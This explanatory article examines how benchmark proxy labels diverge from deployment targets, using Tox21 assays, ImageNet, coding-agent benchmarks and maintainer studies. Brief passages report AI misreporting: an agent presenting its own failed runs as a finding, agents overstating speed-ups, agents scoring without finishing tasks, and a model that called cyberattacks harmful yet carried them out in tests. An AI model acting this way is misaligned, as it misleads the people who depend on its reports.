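# Benchmark proxy labels and deployment labels: how an evaluation can certify decisions that fail on the target quantity

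## What a benchmark label records and what a deployment decision needs

A benchmark is a fixed collection of cases with recorded answers and a rule for scoring a system or candidate against them. Researchers use benchmarks to compare image classifiers, language models, drug candidates and new materials. Companies and regulators use the same scores to decide what to release, buy, approve or test further. Those decisions often depend on a quantity that the benchmark leaves out because it is slow or expensive to measure. For example, a classifier's accuracy on clean photographs is easy to record, but a buyer may need to know its accuracy on blurred ones.

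Mansouri and Arai (2026) observe in *Deployment-complete benchmarking* that a score is evidence only for the response it records. They propose a way to check whether benchmark evidence is enough to settle a decision, and try it on data from toxicology, materials science and computer vision. The toxicology case is small enough to follow by hand.

### Seven assays and an eighth

Tox21 is a programme in which US government agencies, including the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), test large numbers of chemicals on cells. *Modelling the Tox21 10 K chemical profiles for in vivo toxicity prediction* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2016) describes its main screen, which tested about 10,000 pesticides, industrial chemicals, food additives and drugs in triplicate at 15 concentrations. The screen used 30 assays, each a laboratory test for one biological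 response. In 2014 the programme used twelve assays for a public contest, the Tox21 Data Challenge, in which entrants predicted the results from chemical structure. NCATS, the NIH centre that ran the contest, coded each result as 1 for active or 0 for inactive.

Seven of the twelve assays form the "nuclear receptor" panel. Nuclear receptors are proteins that switch genes on or off when a hormone or another chemical binds to them. Despite its name, the panel also includes aromatase, which is an enzyme, and the aryl hydrocarbon receptor, which belongs to a different protein family (Ooka, Lynch and Xia, 2020, *Application of In Vitro Metabolism Activation in High-Throughput Screening*). The other five assays, including SR-p53, measure how cells respond to stress. The active rates below are the shares of labelled compounds in the contest's training data that are active (Ebner, Bartmann and colleagues,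 2025, *Measuring AI Progress in Drug Discovery*).

| Assay | What it detects | Active |
|---|---|---|
| NR-AR | Action on the androgen receptor, which carries male-hormone signals | 4.1% |
| NR-AR-LBD | Binding at the androgen receptor's hormone site | 3.5% |
| NR-AhR | Action on the aryl hydrocarbon receptor, which responds to pollutants such as dioxin | 11.6% |
| NR-Aromatase | Interference with the enzyme that turns androgens into estrogens | 5.0% |
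| NR-ER | Action on the estrogen receptor, which carries female-hormone signals | 12.2% |
| NR-ER-LBD | Binding at the estrogen receptor's hormone site | 5.1% |
| NR-PPAR-gamma | Action on a receptor that regulates metabolism | 2.7% |
| SR-p53 | Activation of p53, a tumour-suppressing protein that responds to DNA damage and other stress | 6.2% |

Mansouri and Arai treat the first seven assay results as the benchmark and the eighth, SR-p53, as the result the decision depends on. A screening team might have a compound's results from the seven assays but not from SR-p53. The team must pass the compound or stop it, and stopping it is correct if SR-p53 would come out active.

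The SR-p53 result is then the *target label*, or *deployment label*, the value of the quantity that the decision depends on. A nuclear-receptor result used in its place is a *proxy label*, a value recorded because it was cheaper, faster or already available. The *benchmark evidence* is everything the benchmark reports about a compound, here a string of seven binary digits. The *deployment action* is passing or stopping the compound. Seven binary digits allow only 128 strings, so many compounds share one, and a rule that uses only the string must treat those compounds alike.

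Mansouri and Arai tested whether the string is enough to make the decision, using compounds with all eight results on file. They split these compounds at random into two halves, and repeated this a hundred times. One half was *calibration data*, cases with known labels for setting a rule. The other half was *held-out data*, whose SR-p53 labels they used only to score the rule. For each held-out compound, the rule looks up the calibration compounds with the same seven digits. If there are at least 50 of them and they all have the same SR-p53 label, the team acts on that label. Otherwise the compound goes to the SR-p53 assay. A *certified decision* is an action that the rule allows without that assay.

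Mansouri and Arai distinguish three senses of "certified". In the first, every compound in a finite set already has its SR-p53 label, so anyone can check whether compounds with the same string have the same label. The result is exact for that set but does not cover other compounds. In the second, a rule is learned from calibration data and applied to new compounds, and it is supported only by an observed error rate. In the third, an interval is derived from modelling assumptions and is only as reliable as those assumptions. The held-out Tox21 decisions are certified in the second sense, so a certified compound can still turn out to be active in SR-p53.

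Roughly a third of the entries in the original contest data are missing, because not every compound went through every assay. Mansouri and Arai took their copy from MoleculeNet, a collection of chemistry benchmarks. According to Ebner and colleagues, MoleculeNet replaced the missing labels with zeros, added a mask to show which zeros to ignore, and swapped the 647 test compounds for 783 others. A later collection, the Therapeutics Data Commons, appears to have dropped the mask, which makes untested compounds look inactive. Mansouri and Arai kept only compounds with complete labels, which should exclude the placeholder zeros. But those compounds may not resemble the rest, so the 6.2% active rate for SR-p53 may not hold among them.

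### The target is also a stand-in

SR-p53 is a target label only because this exercise defines it as one. It comes from a reporter assay, in which engineered cells produce an easily detected enzyme when p53 becomes active. NCATS's *Protocol of P53-BLA-HLM HCT-116 Cell-based Assay for High-throughput Screening* describes a version with added liver enzymes that exposes human colon-cancer cells to the compound for 16 hours. A regulator or a drug company wants to know whether the compound harms people, who may take it or breathe it for years. Using the assay to answer that question relies on a premise stated in *Functional Toxicogenomics* (2010), that one can infer human harm from the toxicity pathways a chemical activates in cells.

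Huang and colleagues applied that premise to 72 measures of toxicity in the living body, most of them in animals. They scored their predictions by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic compound gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Models built on the assay results averaged 0.64 overall and 0.75 on the human measures, though there were only five of those. Models built on chemical structure alone scored 0.78 across all 72 measures, and models using both kinds of data reached 0.84 on the 67 measures where the team could combine them. The assays do carry information about harm, but not enough to clear a drug on their own.

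Metabolism is part of the problem. The liver turns many chemicals into others, some of them more dangerous, but most cell lines used in high-throughput screening have little capacity to do this. In *In Vitro Metabolism and p53 Activation of Genotoxic Chemicals*, Henneberger, Huchthausen and colleagues (2024) found that cyclophosphamide, a chemotherapy drug that works by damaging DNA, did not activate p53 in a reporter assay by itself but did so strongly once metabolic enzymes had acted on it. *Cell-based high-throughput screens for the discovery of chemotherapeutic agents* (2012) describes cell-based tests for DNA damage as notorious for false negatives, and gives missing metabolism as one reason. A chemical can therefore be correctly labeled "inactive" in such an assay and still damage DNA in a patient.

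The distinction is easy to lose in the write-up. NCATS introduced the contest as a study of pathway disruption that "may result in toxic effects". *Identifying Protein Features and Pathways Responsible for Toxicity Using Machine Learning* (2022) uses the same data, with no new measurements, but defines a label of 1 as "active, i.e., toxic". Predicting toxicity in people from this data takes two inferences, from seven assays to SR-p53 and from SR-p53 to people, and Mansouri and Arai's data can test only the first.

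A language model's answers can also serve as proxy labels. Ebner and colleagues gave GPT-OSS 120B, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, the compounds as text, without training it on the task. It reached an AUC of 0.710 on SR-p53, compared with 0.862 for DeepTox, the system of neural networks that won the original contest. Both scores were computed against assay results. If a team skipped the assay and recorded the model's answers as the labels, it would be using the model as a *language-model judge*, a language model that scores outputs in place of a human rater or a measured outcome. The team could then no longer compute a figure like 0.710, because that requires assay results.

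### Ranking candidates and certifying one

People use scores to rank candidates or to certify that one is good enough to act on. Tox21 data serve both purposes. According to Tox21's list of accomplishments, the EPA uses the data to decide which chemicals to test next, and a model of endocrine activity built on the estrogen-receptor results is now an accepted alternative test. A mistake in ranking chemicals for testing delays a test, whereas a mistake in the alternative test may mean that nobody ever runs the original one.

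AUC measures only how well a model ranks active compounds above inactive ones, and leaderboards rank models by it. JKU Linz's *Tox21 Leaderboard* still had DeepTox in first place in July 2026, with an average AUC of 0.847. That is useful to someone choosing a model, but a screening team can't use it to set the threshold between pass and stop, or to predict the errors that threshold will produce. For example, DeepTox's AUC on SR-p53 is 0.862. A model with that AUC might, at one possible threshold, catch 78% of the active compounds and wrongly flag 22% of the inactive ones. Among 1,000 compounds, 62 of them active, it would pass 14 active compounds and stop about 206 inactive ones. Whether this is acceptable depends on how serious each kind of mistake is, which AUC does not measure.

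Much of the dispute over AI benchmarks comes from confusing the two uses. In *Compass and certificate* (2026), Sanmi Koyejo describes a familiar exchange. A policy researcher says that benchmarks are broken because a published score certifies almost nothing about fitness for a real setting. A machine-learning researcher answers that benchmarks have driven a decade of progress and that the field would be lost without them. Koyejo thinks both are right, because the machine-learning researcher is defending benchmarks as a compass, which only has to point towards better systems, while the policy researcher is attacking them as a certificate, which has to justify trust in a particular system. Interviews by Hardy and colleagues (2025), which Koyejo cites, fit this reading. All the interviewees used benchmarks to compare models. Academics found them suitable for tracking research, but people in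 product and policy work often judged benchmarks, including those built in-house for the task, inadequate for substantive decisions.

The consequences of error also fall on different people. A development team that follows a misleading score loses a training cycle, while a bad certificate exposes users who had no part in the measurement to an unready system. Koyejo considers regulators the hardest case. A company that distrusts a benchmark can run a pilot first, whereas a regulator often needs public evidence in advance, from developers who will optimise to meet whatever threshold the rule sets. Certificates exist in narrow fields such as aviation and medical devices, but Koyejo writes that we mostly do not yet know how to build one for open-ended AI systems.

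### The ImageNet re-test

The clearest evidence that a benchmark can show which model is better comes from ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. Image classifiers had competed on it for almost ten years, long enough for people to suspect that the models had adapted to its particular test images. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set of 10,000 images by repeating the original procedure. They took photographs from the same website, Flickr, uploaded in a similar period, and paid online workers to check the labels under the original instructions.

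Accuracy dropped by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the order of the models hardly changed. The top model fell from 82.9% to 72.2% and slipped to third, while the fourth-placed model fell from 82.5% to 72.2% and took first place. These changes in rank are well within the sampling error of about one point. The models in 21st and 64th place kept their ranks. A linear fit gives the new accuracy as about 1.11 times the old, minus 20.2 points.

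Suppose a buyer had required 75% accuracy. At least thirty models meet that requirement on the original images, where the thirtieth scored 77.1%, but none meets it on the new ones. The experiment therefore supports using the original scores to rank models, but not to certify that they will reach 75% on new images.

Recht and colleagues split the drop into three possible parts: adaptation to the old test images, a difference between the two pools of images, and chance in drawing the new sample. Chance is too small to explain the drop. Adaptation should have hurt the later models most, because their designers had tuned against the test set for longest, yet a slope above 1 means that the better models lost less. The remaining explanation is the difference between the pools, and the team recovered the original accuracies almost exactly by keeping only the easiest candidates from the new pool.

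Later work limits this reassurance. Koyejo cites Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), who found that model families are trained towards a benchmark's task to different degrees, which distorts the ranking. Koyejo also cites a 2026 count by Akhtar and colleagues, who found that close to half of widely used benchmarks no longer separate the leading models. Two other 2026 papers in Koyejo's notes report that AI agents can score points without completing the task, and that faulty tasks change the rankings.

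The ImageNet re-test has a more basic limit for the screening team. It used new images but kept the same label, the object in the picture, whereas going from nuclear-receptor assays to SR-p53 changes the label. None of the three parts of Recht and colleagues' analysis covers that change, and a stable ranking on one response is no evidence about the ranking on another, let alone about a pass mark. A good result on proxy labels therefore needs further evidence before it can justify an action that depends on the target.

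## Stating the deployment claim and finding where the benchmark departs from it

Whether a benchmark result can justify an action depends on exactly what someone expects to happen afterwards. "This agent is good at programming" is too vague to be proved wrong. A claim is checkable if a second person could later compare it with records and find it false.

A deployment claim should start with the deployment action and what happens if nobody takes it, because the action determines what else matters. It should then specify the unit of decision, which is whatever gets its own yes or no, and the population of cases the claim covers. The target quantity needs a definition that two people would apply in the same way, a threshold, and a time horizon after which someone will check the result. Finally, the claim should include the consequences of each kind of error and who bears them.

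A hypothetical software company wants a coding agent to repair bugs. A coding agent is a language model that can read and edit files and run programs on its own. It submits each repair as a pull request, a proposed change to the company's code. An engineer normally reviews each pull request before merging it into the product. The company would like to skip this review whenever a change passes its automated tests.

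The company's evidence is the agent's score on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark built from past changes to real software projects. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a model must write a change that passes new tests without breaking what already worked. The table compares the company's claim with what the benchmark provides.

| Part of the claim | The company's entry | What SWE-Bench Pro supplies |
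|---|---|---|
| Action | Merge without review; otherwise send to an engineer | None |
| Unit of decision | One pull request | One attempt at one task |
| Population | Bug reports that customers file against the billing software from January to March | Past feature changes in a set of public and private projects |
| Target quantity | Whether the change repairs the bug and needs no later repair or reversal | Whether the change passes the task's tests |
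| Threshold | At most 5 failures per 100 changes merged without review | None; the benchmark gives a pass rate |
| Time horizon | 60 days after merging | The time the tests take to run |
| Costs and who bears them | Bad merge: wrong bills for customers, emergency work for engineers. Needless review: half an hour of an engineer's time | None |

The claim is that from January to March the company can merge the agent's test-passing repairs to the billing software without review, and that at most 5 in 100 of those repairs will need fixing or reversing within 60 days. In June, anyone with access to the records can count how many did.

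The claim has to state the denominator of its error rate. Suppose the agent opens 1,000 pull requests, the company merges the 600 that pass the tests, and 30 of those go wrong. The *false-decision rate*, the fraction of cases where the decision is wrong according to the target label, is 5% over the 600 merged pull requests but 3% over all 1,000. The claim also has to state the unit of decision. A company that decides once whether to buy the agent can use an average over all its changes, but one that decides on each pull request needs a rule for which changes to merge and which to hold, and the error rate among those it merges.

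Each row whose last two columns differ involves an inference that needs its own evidence. Researchers have measured how badly these inferences can fail, usually for one row at a time.

### Cost in place of need

The best-known failure in the target-quantity row comes from American health care. In 2019, Obermeyer and colleagues examined an algorithm that health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses. The help was meant for patients with the greatest medical need, but the algorithm predicted the cost of each patient's care, which billing records already tracked.

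Cost reflects need only among people who can get care. A very ill person who rarely sees a doctor costs little. Black patients had lower costs than equally ill white patients, so the algorithm gave them lower scores. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of the patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. Better predictions of cost would not have solved the problem, because the algorithm was predicting cost instead of need.

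In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) cite this case and sort the ways a proxy label can mislead into five types. Using cost to stand for need is an example of *outcome measurement error*, a systematic difference between the recorded label and the quantity people care about. It can affect any task, even one whose labels are only people's opinions of whether a comment is toxic. The other four types arise when the decision itself affects the outcome, as it does when a company merges code.

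*Intervention effects* occur when past decisions changed the recorded outcomes, as happens when an engineer reviews an agent's code. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, inspected 364 pull requests that coding agents had written and open-source projects had merged. In 56 of them (15.4%), a reviewer had asked for revisions or made corrections before merging. If the company used its record of reviewed changes to forecast the outcomes of unreviewed ones, it would credit the agent with its engineers' repairs.

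*Selective labels* are outcomes that people observe under only one of the possible decisions. A court learns whether a defendant gets rearrested while on bail only if it grants bail, and the company learns what a change does to its customers only if it merges the change. *Selection bias* makes this worse. If engineers have mostly merged short changes, the company has little record of the effects of long ones. *Confounding* occurs when an unrecorded factor influenced both the decision and the outcome. For example, an engineer may know that one part of the program is fragile and turn down changes to it, so the merged changes look safer than the agent's changes are in general.

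Guerdan and colleagues write Y* for the target, Y for the proxy and X for the information available at the time of prediction. Building a decision tool takes two steps. In the measurement step, developers assume some relation between Y* and the recorded data, and use it to produce a label. In the prediction step, they train a model to predict that label from X. Accuracy on new cases tests only the prediction step, because the new cases carry the same kind of label as the old ones. If nobody has recorded Y*, more data of the same kind cannot test the measurement step. Guerdan and colleagues list five earlier methods for combining human and machine judgement that assume Y* = Y.

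### Passing tests and getting merged

A coding benchmark counts a change as successful if it passes automated tests, whereas in a real open-source project a maintainer decides what to merge. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared test results with maintainers' decisions in a study published in March 2026. Four maintainers from three Python projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. The pull requests were attempts at tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the older benchmark that SWE-Bench Pro's designers set out to improve on.

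Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided each agent's acceptance rate by 0.68.

This correction assumes that maintainers accept 68% of good changes, meaning those good enough to merge, and no bad ones. If q is the share of an agent's changes that are good, maintainers accept 0.68 × q of the total, and dividing by 0.68 recovers q. An acceptance rate of 34% becomes 50%. If maintainers also accept some bad changes, the corrected rate is too high. But they may have recognised some of the human-written changes, which were already in their projects, and accepted them more readily. The 68% figure would then overstate how often they accept good work, and the corrected rate would be too low.

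After the correction, the test pass rate was still about 24 percentage points above the maintainers' approval rate, and the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Some of these changes were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke unrelated code or did not solve the reported problem. Judged by the tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had even odds of completing a task that takes a person about 50 minutes, compared with about 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers' decisions, though METR considers such estimates rough.

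The models in the study date from mid-2024 to late 2025, and each had a single attempt. Human contributors usually revise their work after comments, so METR does not treat the result as a limit on what agents can do. But the software company proposes to use the agent without a reviewer. The agent would get no comments to respond to, so a single attempt fairly represents the company's plan.

Newer benchmarks are designed to build the maintainer's standards into the score. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) cite METR's experiments as evidence that tests alone are not enough. They work at Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. More than 20 maintainers spent over 40 hours on each task, writing down what a change must do before they would merge it. Some criteria are "blockers", meaning that a maintainer would refuse any change that failed one. Such a change scores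 zero, and any other change scores the weighted share of criteria it meets.

One task required a function that prints warnings, and every warning in the program had to go through it. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the new function and wrote the rest directly to the error output. The result on screen is the same, so tests can miss the difference. But if someone later changes where the function sends its warnings, only the first line will go to the new place. A maintainer had classed this flaw as a blocker, so the solution failed.

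Claude Opus 5.5 has the best score, 45.5%, in Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a harder version from October. This score doesn't measure the share of changes that a maintainer would merge. A change scores at most 100% if it clears every blocker and zero otherwise, so the share that clears them all is at least 45.5% and could be well above it. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, an outside description of the previous version, notes that Cognition reports a pass rate separately. The company needs that pass rate because its threshold counts failed changes and gives no partial credit.

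FrontierCode is still a proxy for a maintainer's decision. Maintainers wrote the criteria but do not review each model's changes, and a language model applies some of the criteria, including those for code quality. Cognition also ranks its own model, SWE-2, against competitors' models, which is a reason for caution. However, the harder version hurt SWE-2 more than most, moving it from third to sixth among the eight models compared.

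Partial credit can hide that none of the work was acceptable. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that staff regularly do at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, and graded the results by the standards for human employees. The best-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Yet Epoch would have rejected or returned all of this work if an employee had submitted it. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on response length that 22% of the runs gave no answer, then presented these failures as a finding about the models under test.

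In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models, including the two at the top of Epoch's general capability index, met the employee standard. The choice of tasks partly explains this result. Hong and colleagues had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. The remaining tasks can therefore show what models still get wrong at Epoch, but they understate how much of its work a model can already take over.

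The Remote Labor Index sets a similar standard for freelance projects such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's, and the score is the share of projects where the AI's work is at least as good. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, up from 2.5% for the best agent when the index first appeared. This standard is stricter than a rubric with partial credit, but the evaluators' judgment is a proxy for that of the client who would have to pay.

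### A model alone and a model with its user

The deployed system often includes a person, but the benchmark usually scores a model by itself. Researchers at the University of Oxford measured the difference in a randomised trial with 1,298 people, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. Participants read descriptions of medical problems, then had to name a relevant condition and decide what kind of care to seek. Each participant used one of three language models or, in the control group, any source they liked.

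The models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when the researchers gave them the descriptions directly. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than the control group. A user has to decide which symptoms to mention and which part of the answer to believe, and testing the model alone leaves out both steps.

Comparison with the control group shows that using the models did not help people name the condition. Without that comparison, a success rate of about a third could have looked like a modest benefit. The three models date from 2024, and current ones may be easier for patients to use. But a higher score for the model alone would not show this, because the three models already scored high on their own.

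The score also depends on the software around the model. Cognition runs models through programs such as Claude Code and Codex, which give them access to files and tools, and Epoch AI records which program produced each score. If the software company connects the same model to its own program, the published score is for a different system.

A model's answers about an action may also differ from what it does. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported in October 2026 that a model often called a cyberattack harmful when asked about it separately, but still carried out such attacks in tests.

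### Labels that reject good work

Most of the departures so far made a system look better than it was. A proxy label can also fail work that meets the target. OpenAI checked the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro for both kinds of fault. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then examined these in detail, with a researcher making the final judgement, and found 200 broken, or 27.4% of the public tasks. Experienced engineers, with five reviewing each task, put the number at 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its earlier recommendation of the benchmark.

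Some of the tests check for details that the instructions never mention. Lu and colleagues give exact function names and the wording of error messages as typical examples. This happens because a programmer usually writes a test for one particular change, without considering other solutions. Other tasks have instructions that leave out a requirement or contradict the tests. A good solution can fail in all these cases. Weak tests, by contrast, let incomplete solutions pass. The engineers chose weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the AI agents did so in 4.1%.

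We have no reason to expect the two kinds of error to cancel. According to OpenAI, the pass rate of leading models on these tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and no broken one would score 70%. A model that scored 80.3% must therefore have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. It may have guessed the unstated requirements, or weak tests may have accepted its incomplete work. The company would need to know which, since only the second would harm its customers.

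The rate of unfair failures varies between benchmarks. METR's maintainers looked at 31 changes, covering 27 tasks, that had failed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, which people had already screened for unfair tests. They found a wrongly rejected change in only one task. But the 31 changes were not a random sample, and OpenAI has separately dropped SWE-bench Verified over design faults and contamination.

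Human decisions produce false rejections as well. Peralta and colleagues examined 353 agent-written pull requests that projects had closed without merging. Only 126 (35.7%) showed a clear technical failure. Another 110 (31.2%) were closed for workflow reasons, such as duplication or inactivity, and 117 (33.1%) had no visible reason. Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, found that maintainers usually give no reason when they mark a pull request as low-quality AI output. The reasons they do give range from failed builds to "looks AI to me". If every closed pull request is counted as an agent failure, the failure rate partly reflects how busy or suspicious the maintainers were.

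### When the better label is also a proxy

A maintainer's decision is closer to the company's target than a test result is, but a merged change can still be bad. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,262 cases in which coding agents had tried to make open-source software faster or less wasteful. They re-ran 30 fixes projects had merged. Eighteen met their criterion for delivering the improvement, three improved performance by less than the agent had claimed, and nine showed no significant gain or made performance worse. Fourteen of the 30 also changed how the program behaved on inputs the tests did not cover.

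Even if the sample were random, nine out of 30 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 49%, and Qi and colleagues re-ran only merged fixes that also changed a test. But the result is enough to show that a merged speed-up can't be assumed to be real.

The study also suggests what the merge label reflects instead. Acceptance rose with the agent's track record in a project, from between 31% and 37% to 70%. It also rose with the share of other agent-written pull requests that the project had merged before, from 33% to 84%. Fixes with tests were accepted no more often than fixes without them. In one case, Devin reported cutting a calculation from about six seconds to 70 milliseconds. A maintainer merged the fix 1.1 hours after Devin submitted it, and nobody reported repeating the measurement.

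Agents often supply little for a maintainer to check. Only 11% of the fixes Qi and colleagues studied came with a performance test or benchmark. They also cite Peng and colleagues (2026), who found that 45.7% of 324 performance pull requests by agents described some form of validation, compared with 63.6% of 83 by people. Rejection is no more reliable as a label for performance. In a pilot with only three runs per fix, Qi and colleagues re-ran 23 rejected fixes that had reported a speed-up, and the claim held for six.

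The company's target, no repair or reversal within 60 days, can only be checked after the merge. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 merged pull requests by agents and found that the odds of a later fix were 1.62 times those for human work in the same projects. If 10% of human changes needed a fix, about 15% of agent changes would. The changes that later needed fixing looked almost the same at merge time as the others, so checking the usual signals more carefully would not have caught many of them.

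Later fixes are also an imperfect record of faults, because somebody has to notice a fault before it can be fixed, and that can take years. There is always another label that would be slightly better, so the company needs a reason to settle on one.

Guerdan and colleagues describe a thought experiment called the "Oracle Test", which they take from Chouldechova and colleagues, who used it on risk scores for child welfare. The evaluator imagines a model that predicts the chosen label perfectly, then considers what concerns remain. These cannot be about prediction, so they are usually about the label.

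Tying the test to the action gives a stopping rule. Suppose the company knew the label with certainty for every case. If no further fact could change the action, the label can serve as the target. If some further fact could change the action and someone can observe it within the time horizon, that fact belongs in the target label. If nobody can observe it in time, the company should stop at the last label it can observe, state the remaining step in the claim as an assumption, and name whoever accepts the risk. Whether a fact is reason enough to change the action depends on the consequences of error, so the people who bear those consequences should have a say.

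To partly check an assumption of this kind, Guerdan and colleagues suggest training a model on one proxy and testing it against several others that experts consider reasonable. Good results on all of them are some evidence for the chosen proxy, though the proxies may share a fault.

Under the rule, a company assessing a fix that should make software faster cannot stop at the maintainer's decision. Even if it knew exactly which fixes a maintainer would merge, a failed re-run could still change its mind, and a re-run is possible before merging. The company can stop once it knows the change in speed, any change in behaviour and any repairs needed over the next 60 days. It might still wonder whether customers like the product better, but the answer would hardly make it reverse a working fix.

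The same label can be an adequate target for one action but not for another. If a screening team is only choosing chemicals for the next laboratory test, the SR-p53 result may be an adequate target, provided the next test can catch a harmful chemical that SR-p53 missed. If a regulator is deciding whether to approve a drug, harm to patients could overturn the decision even if the SR-p53 prediction was perfect. Some of that harm may take years to appear, so the regulator would have to state how far the approval relies on the assumption that cells in a dish respond as patients do.

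## Checking whether the benchmark evidence could settle the decision at all

Once a team has chosen its target label, it can check whether the benchmark evidence is enough to make the decision. If two candidates have identical evidence but need different actions, any rule that uses only that evidence will be wrong about one of them. Mansouri and Arai built a test on this fact. It requires cases with known target labels, and a team can run it before fitting a model or choosing a threshold.

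### The test and why it works

Let E be the benchmark evidence for a candidate and D the correct deployment action. In the Tox21 example, E is the string of seven digits and D is passing or stopping the compound. The evidence settles the decision if some rule φ gives the correct action for every candidate, so that D = φ(E). An *evidence group*, which Mansouri and Arai call a fiber, consists of all candidates with the same E. The rule φ exists exactly when the correct action is the same for all candidates within each evidence group.

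To see why, suppose the rule exists. Two candidates in the same group have the same E, so the rule gives them the same action. Since the rule is always correct, that action is correct for both candidates. Candidates in the same group therefore cannot have different correct actions.

For the other direction, suppose all candidates with the same value of E need the same action. Then a lookup table that lists that action for each value of E is correct for every candidate.

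A *mixed group*, whose members need different actions, therefore proves that the evidence is insufficient, even if the group contains only two candidates. For example, if two compounds are inactive in all seven nuclear-receptor assays but only one of them activates p53, the seven assays can't settle the decision. Uniform groups show only that the evidence settles the decision for the candidates in the data.

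Further calculation on the seven results cannot separate the compounds in a mixed group. If the team combines the results into a toxicity score, compounds with the same string get the same score, so the score can merge groups but cannot split them. Because the score is computed from E, a rule based on the score that was always right would also be a rule based on E that was always right, and no such rule exists. The same applies to a confidence level or a calibrated probability computed from the seven digits. A probability of 5% can be correct for the compounds with a given string, but it cannot be used to identify which of them are active.

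Information from outside E can help, such as the compound's chemical structure, another assay, the internal state of a prediction model, or a physical law that rules out some possibilities. Adding any of these creates a larger E, and the team has to run the test again on the larger E.

### Measuring how much remains open

The test gives a yes or no for the whole benchmark, and on real data the answer is nearly always no. Mansouri and Arai therefore measure how far the evidence falls short. Suppose 200 candidates fall into four evidence groups, and a candidate is positive if the correct action is to stop it.

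| Group | Candidates | Positive | Negative | Errors if the team follows the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| B | 60 | 12 | 48 | 12 |
| C | 40 | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| D | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 200 | 42 | 158 | 22 |

The *certifiable fraction*, Cert, is the share of candidates in groups that need only one action. Groups A and D qualify and contain 100 of the 200 candidates, so Cert is 50%. The other 100 candidates are ambiguous.

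*Err* is the error rate of the best rule that uses only the evidence. When both kinds of mistake are equally bad, that rule assigns each group its majority label. Here it makes 22 errors among 200 candidates, so *Err* is 11%.

The *normalised ambiguity*, ρ, is Err divided by the error rate of a team that ignores the evidence and treats every candidate like the overall majority. Such a team would pass all 200 candidates and make 42 errors, or 21%, so ρ is 11/21, or about 0.52. The value of ρ is 0 when the evidence settles every case and 1 when using it prevents no errors.

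All of the improvement comes from group D. Groups B and C have a negative majority, as the full set does, so the evidence changes no decision there. This also shows a weakness in ρ. If group B had 3 positives and group C had 19, Err and ρ would stay the same, although group C would be almost half positive and an obvious place to spend money on further tests. ρ counts errors, weighting false positives and false negatives equally, and evidence can be useful for other purposes even when ρ is 1.

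### What the public audits found

Mansouri and Arai applied these measures to five public datasets. The last three rows of the table use terms from materials science. A spin defect is a flaw in a crystal that can hold quantum information for a short time. Formation energy is the energy change when a compound forms from its elements. A band gap is the energy needed to free an electron so that it can carry current.

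| Data | Benchmark evidence | Decision | Ambiguous | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tox21 | Seven nuclear-receptor results | Is the compound active in SR-p53? | 97.9% | 0.85 |
| Vision | Predicted digit, correctness and confidence on a clean image | Is the classifier also right on four corrupted versions? | 22.7% | 0.65 |
| Spin defects | How long the material holds the information by itself | Does it last over 1 millisecond on a supporting layer? | 23.0% | At least 0.98 |
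| Matbench Discovery | Predicted formation energy | Is the crystal stable? | 100% | 1.00 |
| JARVIS | Predicted formation energy | Is the band gap above 1 electronvolt? | 100% | 0.89 |

The vision figure is a median over eight classifiers and 25 random splits of a handwritten-digit dataset. The median certifiable fraction was 0% in both materials benchmarks, calculated over 67 prediction files for Matbench Discovery and 15 models for JARVIS, with the predictions sorted into 20 equal-sized bands.

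The spin-defect result is the easiest to interpret. Of 187 host materials, 43 passed the threshold on some supporting layers and failed on others. The benchmark evidence doesn't include which layer is used, so it can't determine whether those 43 hosts will pass, however accurate the measurement.

The Tox21 result is less bad than it sounds, because a few large groups can produce it. Mansouri and Arai write of "97.9% mixed Tox21 fibers", but their formula counts candidates, so the figure should mean that 97.9% of compounds belong to a mixed group. In the contest data, the active rates of the seven assays add up to 44.2%, so if those rates held here, at least 55.8% of compounds would be inactive in all seven. These compounds would share one string of assay results and so form one group, and a single SR-p53 active among them would put more than half the dataset in a mixed group.

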